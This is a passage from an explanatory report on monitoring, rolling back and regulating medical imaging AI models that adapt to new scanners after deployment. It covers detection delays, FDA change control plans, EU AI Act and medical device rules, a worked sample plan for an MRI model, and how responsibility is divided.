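cases, where τ is now the highest tolerable error rate and r is the rate after the change. The constant A controls false alarms: the chance of one in the first m cases is at most m/A. To keep this chance below 5 per cent over 1,000 labelled cases, A must be 20,000.

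The table applies the formula to a site that tolerates 10 per cent error and labels ten randomly chosen scans a week. The last column gives the sample size needed for a single planned check with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise in error.

| New error rate | Labelled cases, continuous monitoring | Weeks at 10 labels a week | Labelled cases, one planned check |
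|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 810 | 81 | 250 |
| 20% | 220 | 22 | 70 |
| 30% | 64 | 6 | 20 |

The formula gives only the leading term, so actual delays may be longer. A small site could take a year and a half to detect a rise of five points. Mayo's least-used algorithm runs about three times a week, so even if staff labelled every scan, they would take about 17 months to detect a rise in the error rate from 10 to 20 per cent.

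A rise in missed disease takes even longer to detect, because only patients with the disease count. The site would need about 220 confirmed cancers to detect a rise in the share of missed cancers from 10 to 20 per cent. If 1 per cent of patients have cancer, that means 22,000 scans, or more than four years at 100 scans a week. A small site could pool its results with other sites that run the same fixed version on the same scanner type. It could not do this if each site's model adapts separately, because the sites would no longer be running the same version.

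Changes in the images can indicate when to label more. Cao's method starts intensive labelling when the inputs change, but uses only the labels to decide whether to raise an alarm, because similar input changes can have opposite effects on accuracy. In Cao's example, a model trained on Californian survey data had a 17.1 per cent error rate in predicting income. Its error fell to 14.9 per cent in Washington, DC, but rose to 27.8 per cent in South Dakota, although the inputs had shifted by comparable amounts. A harmless but lasting change can lead the method to request nearly every label, so a hospital needs to limit the time its readers spend labelling.

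### An operating procedure

The steps below combine these methods for a site that lets a model carry its changes from one patient to the next.

1. Keep a locked copy of the original model and run it on every scan. Record how often its answer differs from the adapted model's, separately for each scanner and software version.

2. Label a random sample from each scanner at fixed intervals. Include scans that both models call normal, since neither model's output would lead anyone to review them. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests a similar audit, in which radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays that an AI system has called normal. Reports of harm are a poor substitute because staff report few problems with medical devices.

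3. Store the model version with every report. The record should include the adapted weights, normalisation statistics, thresholds, preprocessing version and scanner software, as well as the original model's output. If the method uses a teacher network or a memory of earlier images, save those too.

4. Return to the original weights when a scanner or its software changes. Hold further updates until staff have compared both models on labelled scans from the new set-up, and then restart the monitor.

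5. Write the stopping rule before the first update, and name the person who can apply it. Updates should stop if the monitor raises an alarm, if a labelled sample exceeds the error limit, if one diagnosis takes over the predictions, or if the two models disagree more often than a set limit.

Saving every version of a model can take little space. A network with 30 million parameters at 4 bytes each takes 120 megabytes, so 10,000 full copies would take 1.2 terabytes. If the method changes only 1 per cent of the parameters, storing just those for all 10,000 versions takes 12 gigabytes. Gu and colleagues note that such records make a model's updates traceable.

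After an alarm, the site should restore the last version that passed a labelled check, not the previous day's. The harm may have begun long before the alarm, so every version since that check is suspect. If the method uses a teacher model, the site should restore the teacher as well, because a damaged teacher would soon pull the restored model back towards the same errors.

The detection delay also determines how many past reports need review. If an alarm comes 22 weeks after the error rate rose, a site with 100 scans a week will have issued about 2,200 reports. The site can compare the saved outputs of the adapted and original models and send the cases where they differ to a reader first. If they differ on 5 per cent of cases, the reader starts with 110.

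The original model may be unsuitable for the new scanner, so stopping the updates does not guarantee a safe result. Until the original model has passed a check on labelled scans from that scanner, radiologists should read the scans without either the original or the adapted model. The site should also rehearse its response to an alarm. In Han and colleagues' tests, some automatic responses intervened too often on clean data, and others did not stop the model's errors from growing out of control.

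## Meet medical device rules for models that change after approval

A regulator authorises a medical device on evidence about a particular version. Once a model adapts at a hospital, it is no longer that version, so the manufacturer needs either a new authorisation or advance permission for the change. To get advance permission, the manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which sets out the changes it will make and how it will test each one.

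Congress added predetermined change control plans to US device law in December 2022. Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024) explains that a manufacturer does not need a new application for a change that follows an authorised plan. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes what a plan should contain in its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). This guidance, which the National Law Review dates to 18 August 2025, replaced a 2024 version with the same title and keeps the same three parts. According to the consultancy StarFish Medical, it still covers models that update automatically. The details below come from the 2024 text, so a manufacturer should check them against the current one.

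### The three parts of a US change plan

- The description of modifications lists each planned change, the reason for it and its limits.
- The modification protocol covers the data, the retraining, the tests, the acceptance criteria and the release of the update.
- The impact assessment compares the device with and without each change, then considers all the changes together.

FDA recommends keeping to a small number of specific changes, each of which the manufacturer can test. The changes must stay within the device's intended use. They can include supporting new makes and models of imaging machine, or changing how the software normalises its inputs.

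One of FDA's hypothetical examples is close to a scanner replacement. A product is designed to detect misplaced feeding tubes on chest X-rays, and its plan allows the manufacturer to add X-ray machines. The manufacturer retrains the model on new data and can release the update without a new application if a statistical test shows that the model performs equally well on the new and old machines. In another example, the plan for a skin lesion product allows any smartphone camera that meets a minimum specification. A heat-sensing camera is outside that plan, so adding one requires a new application.

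If a manufacturer departs from its plan, FDA can seize the device or seek a court order to stop its sale. In a third example, a manufacturer retrains ventilator software for patients at particular sites, as its plan allows, but needs a new application because it has to use a different reference standard from the one in the plan. By the same logic, if a plan calls for two specialist readers and a hospital can find only one, the manufacturer would need a new application to go ahead with one.

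### Automatic updates and updates at a single site

In the 2024 text, FDA says it will consider plans for automatic changes, and it lists continuous adaptation during use among the possible update frequencies. It acknowledges that automatic changes are more complex to review, suggests firm limits on what they can do, and advises manufacturers to discuss them with the agency first. If changes differ between sites, the plan should state which local conditions justify them.

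Versions could become hard to track. If 50 hospitals each updated their copy daily, there would be 18,250 versions a year. FDA wants the labelling, which includes the instructions for use, to describe the version each user has, including changes made for one site. A new version can also require a new device identifier. The 2024 text leaves unclear whether each automatic weight change creates a new version for these purposes.

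Other countries may be stricter. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), where national regulators coordinate their rules, warns in *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) that some jurisdictions may not allow changes for a single hospital or patient, and that some do not accept change plans at all.

IMDRF also asks manufacturers to consider how local and global changes interact. Suppose a hospital's copy of a model has its own scales and shifts, fitted to the manufacturer's original weights. If the manufacturer then releases a retrained model to all its customers, those scales and shifts may not suit the new weights. The hospital would have to discard its local changes, adapt the new model and test it again.

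Principles the FDA developed with the Canadian and UK regulators include a way to detect a change that fails its criteria, then reverse it or stop its release.

A hospital can look for signs of adaptation in a product's public documents. FDA recommends that the labelling mention any authorised plan, and that the public summary describe the planned changes and tests. But a plan does not necessarily mean that the product adapts to unlabelled scans. In FDA's X-ray and ultrasound examples, the manufacturer collects data, retrains the model and tests it before release. So a hospital should ask the vendor directly whether any weights, stored statistics or thresholds change between patients.

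### Updates without labels still need labelled tests

FDA distinguishes the data used to change a model from the data used to test it. An adaptation method can update a model without labels, but the manufacturer still needs a reference standard to test the updated model. An unlabelled update could therefore meet FDA's recommendations if someone labels a separate set of scans for testing. A method with no labels at any stage probably could not, because the manufacturer would have nothing to check the model's outputs against.

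FDA recommends test data that are independent of the training data, representative of the patients, and hidden from the model's developers. The data should generally come from several sites, but scans from other sites would not show whether an update meant for one hospital works there. A manufacturer would have to justify using a local test set.

Pseudo-labels are a poor substitute for a reference standard. The FDA asks whether errors in the reference standard are independent of the device's errors. If a model were scored against its own predictions, its measured accuracy would always be 100 per cent.

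Using a teacher model as the reference reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose a two-class model and its teacher are each wrong about 20 of 100 patients, and both are wrong about 15 of the same patients. They disagree about only 10 patients, so the model appears to be 90 per cent accurate when its true accuracy is 80 per cent.

Checking the acceptance criteria also requires labelled scans. FDA recommends comparing each updated model with both the original and the previous version, and checking that better sensitivity does not come with an unacceptable loss of specificity. If an update fails and cannot be fixed, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the update. A plan could also stop an update early if entropy is too high or an outline is implausible, but these checks cannot replace the comparison with earlier versions.

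Frequent updates make the tests less reliable. A site could store a labelled test set and rerun it after every update without labelling more scans. Each test might have a 2.5 per cent chance of passing a version that is just bad enough to be unacceptable. If the site updated on 250 working days a year and every version were that bad, about six would pass. Repeated use can also tune a model to the test set, and FDA asks how manufacturers will prevent this. A stored set can go out of date too, such as after a software upgrade like the one in Scottish breast screening. It is much easier to justify a plan that adapts the model once, tests it and then freezes it.

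### Resetting after every scan may count as a fixed algorithm

Episodic adaptation can change the weights for every patient, so nobody could test each version before use. A manufacturer could instead argue that the whole procedure is one fixed algorithm. Let θ₀ be the original weights, A the adaptation procedure and f the network. With a reset after every scan, the output for scan x is

f(x; A(θ₀, x))

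Apart from the scan, everything in this expression is fixed before authorisation. The temporary weights are then an intermediate step in the calculation, like the mean brightness of the image, and the device itself has not changed. With continual adaptation, the output for scan number t is

f(x_t; A(θ_{t−1}, x_t))

where θ_{t−1} depends on the earlier patients.

This argument is not a regulator's ruling. The 2024 guidance applies to devices whose software automatically modifies the model, and FDA could decide that temporary changes count as modifications. IMDRF does not discuss models that reset. Even if regulators accept the argument, adding such a procedure to a product already on sale would change that product and might need its own authorisation.

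The argument also fails for some methods that appear to treat each scan separately.

| Method | What can affect a later result | Could it count as fixed? |
|---|---|---|
| InTEnt | Nothing from other scans | Yes |
| MuVi | Nothing, because it restores the original weights | Yes, if any random steps are repeatable |
| Karani and colleagues' normaliser | The first scan from the new scanner, if later searches start from its settings | Only if the manufacturer fixes those settings |
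| New statistics from a batch | The other scans in the batch | Not for one patient's scan alone |
| Chen and colleagues' prompts | A memory of earlier images | No |
| Tent without resets | All earlier updates | No |

A manufacturer can check whether a model carries over changes between patients by processing one scan, then scans from several hundred other patients, then the first scan again. If the two outputs for the first scan differ, either changes have carried over or a random step is not repeatable.

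### European rules on systems that keep learning

In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation covers medical AI devices, and the AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI systems. According to OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), a summary of the European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), most AI devices that need a notified body (an organisation that checks devices before sale) count as high-risk. Manufacturers can use one quality system for both laws, provided they meet all the requirements of each.

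Article 15 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on sale. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the inputs for future operations. Training on pseudo-labels fits this description closely, because the model's outputs become its next training labels.

Entropy minimisation is less clearly a feedback loop, because it does not store outputs as labels. But the model's predictions still influence its next update, which is how Nielen and colleagues' breast tissue model collapsed. A manufacturer would be wise to treat this as a feedback loop too.

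Under Article 43, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. For systems that continue to learn, a change does not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

The exception covers changes to the system "and its performance", so describing the update rule may not be enough. Tent's rule, for example, is fully specified, yet its effect on Dice has ranged from large gains to large losses. A provider could instead specify a permitted range of performance, but would need tests on labelled scans to show that updated versions stay within it.

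The Medical Device Regulation has no equivalent to the AI Act's exception for systems that learn. A notified body must approve changes to a device it has certified if they could affect safety or performance. An update that qualifies for the AI Act's exception might therefore still need approval under the device rules. Al-Faruque (2025) reports in *MDCG guidance clarifies requirements for AI products under AI Act* that *MDCG 2025-6* also covers predetermined changes. COMPAMED's *AI Medical Devices* stresses the need to monitor devices that continue to learn after deployment.

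The EU also changed the dates for high-risk duties when it amended the AI Act in 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in the National Law Review, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products already covered by EU product safety law, including medical devices, though the Medical Device Regulation itself already applies. GMP Publishing tells manufacturers of medical AI to prepare for full compliance from 2 August 2027, which was the date before the amendment.

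### A sample change plan for a new MRI scanner

Suppose a hospital uses a product that outlines brain tumours in adults, and replaces its MRI scanner with one from another vendor. The product's manufacturer wants a plan that lets it adapt the model to the new scanner. The numbers in this plan are invented for the example, and no regulator has prescribed them.

| Part of the plan | Content |
|---|---|
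| Permitted change | One update to the scales and shifts of the normalisation layers, using unlabelled scans from 60 patients. All other weights stay the same, and the model is then frozen. |
| Scanners covered | 3-tesla scanners that produce the same four MRI sequences at the same resolution |
| Outside the plan | Children, other types of tumour, low-field scanners and missing sequences |
| Local test set | 90 other patients with tumours and 30 without. Two neuroradiologists outline each tumour without seeing the model's output, and a third settles disagreements. |
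| Early limits | Stop if any scale changes by more than 20 per cent, or if the model outlines no tumour in more than 5 of the 60 patients. |
| Rollback | Keep the original model installed. Withdraw the update if the scanner's software changes or a later labelled sample fails the criteria. |
| Notice to users | Tell radiologists the date, the test results and any known weaknesses before the switch. Print the model version on every report. |

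If the hospital scans 15 patients with brain tumours a week, it needs ten weeks to collect the 60 unlabelled and 90 labelled cases. During that time, its radiologists would outline tumours without relying on the model.

IMDRF describes good acceptance criteria as quantitative, statistically sound, appropriate to the risk and clinically meaningful. This plan has four:

1. On the new scanner, the adapted model's mean Dice is higher than the original's, with a 95 per cent confidence interval entirely above zero.
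2. The adapted model's mean Dice on the new scanner is less than 0.05 below the original's on the old scanner, even at the lower end of the confidence interval.
3. No more than 4 of the 90 patients with tumours lose over 0.10 in Dice. With 4 such patients, the true share could still be almost 10 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.
4. The adapted model marks a tumour in no more of the 30 tumour-free patients than the original does.

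Suppose the original model scored 0.85 on 300 patients from the old scanner. On the new one, the original scores 0.80 and the adapted model 0.84. If the standard deviation of the changes is 0.10, the margin of error for the mean gain is

1.96 × 0.10/√90 = 0.02

The interval for the gain runs from 0.02 to 0.06, so the update meets the first criterion.

The second criterion compares two different groups of patients. If Dice has a standard deviation of 0.15 in each group, the margin is

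1.96 × 0.15 × √(1/90 + 1/300) = 0.035

The adapted model is 0.01 below the old standard, and the lower end of the interval is 0.045 below it, so the update narrowly meets this criterion too.

The update would probably fail the third criterion. If the changes follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.10, about 8 per cent of patients, or about 7 of the 90, lose more than 0.10. The plan allows 4. The manufacturer would have to record the failure and withhold the update. It could not raise the limit to 7 after seeing the results, because changing the plan generally needs a new authorisation.

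The original model would not qualify for the new scanner either. It scores 0.05 below the old standard, and the lower end of its interval is 0.085 below. Unless the plan permits another change, such as fine-tuning on labelled scans, the hospital cannot use either model on the new scanner. A manufacturer should therefore include such an alternative from the start, with a separate test set so that the first attempt does not influence the second.

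A plan also has to address small tumours. If only 25 patients in the test set have small tumours, the margin of error for their mean change is about 0.04. The manufacturer would need more of these patients to rule out a loss of 0.03, unless the model's performance on them improved.

If an update did pass, comparing measurements for patients in follow-up would need particular care. Suppose a tumour measured 10 ml on the old scanner with the original model and now measures 8.5 ml on the new scanner with the adapted model. The tumour may have shrunk, or the change of scanner and model may have reduced the measurement. The FDA asks manufacturers whether they will rerun earlier patient data on the updated model and tell users about clinically meaningful differences. The scan report should at least state that the two volumes are not directly comparable.

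### Who answers for a local update

A manufacturer is responsible for the method when its software adapts within an authorised plan. FDA addresses its guidance to manufacturers and expects them to monitor safety and performance after each change. Responsibility is less clear when hospital staff start the update, supply the scans or label the test set. IMDRF suggests that a plan describe how the manufacturer and the hospital will work together on local changes, but does not divide responsibility between them.

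Under Article 16 of the EU Medical Device Regulation, anyone, including a hospital, who modifies a device already on the market in a way that may affect its compliance takes on the manufacturer's obligations. The article exempts anyone who adapts a device for an individual patient without changing its intended purpose, but it is uncertain whether this could cover software that adjusts its weights for each patient. A separate exemption allows hospitals to make devices for their own use under certain conditions.

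Similarly, under the AI Act, a hospital that makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on a provider's duties. Otherwise it is normally a deployer, meaning an organisation that uses the system under its own authority. In the Medical Device Regulation, a "user" is the person who operates the device, such as a radiologist. According to GMP Publishing, *MDCG 2025-6* clarifies the difference between "deployer" and "user".

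| Situation | Who probably answers for it | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| The software adapts itself within the plan | Manufacturer | How far the hospital must check the scans that drive the update |
| Hospital staff approve an update under the plan | Manufacturer for the method, hospital for following the instructions | Who answers if the hospital's readers label the test set badly |
| The hospital changes the model outside the plan | In the EU, usually the hospital | In the US, when a change for in-house use makes a hospital a manufacturer |
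| A scanner upgrade makes an earlier update unsafe | Depends on the instructions and the contract | Whether the manufacturer must detect the upgrade or the hospital must report it |

A hospital that deploys the system must also make sure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. An adapting model updates itself on those inputs, so a batch of wrongly prepared scans could affect later patients.

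Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for a suitable period of at least six months. Six months is too short for a small site, which could take over a year to detect a rise in errors. By then, it could have deleted the records of the update that caused the rise.

A contract can settle some of these questions before the first update. It should state who labels the test scans, who approves the update, who can withdraw it, and who stores the earlier versions. It should also require the hospital to tell the manufacturer about scanner software upgrades before installing them.
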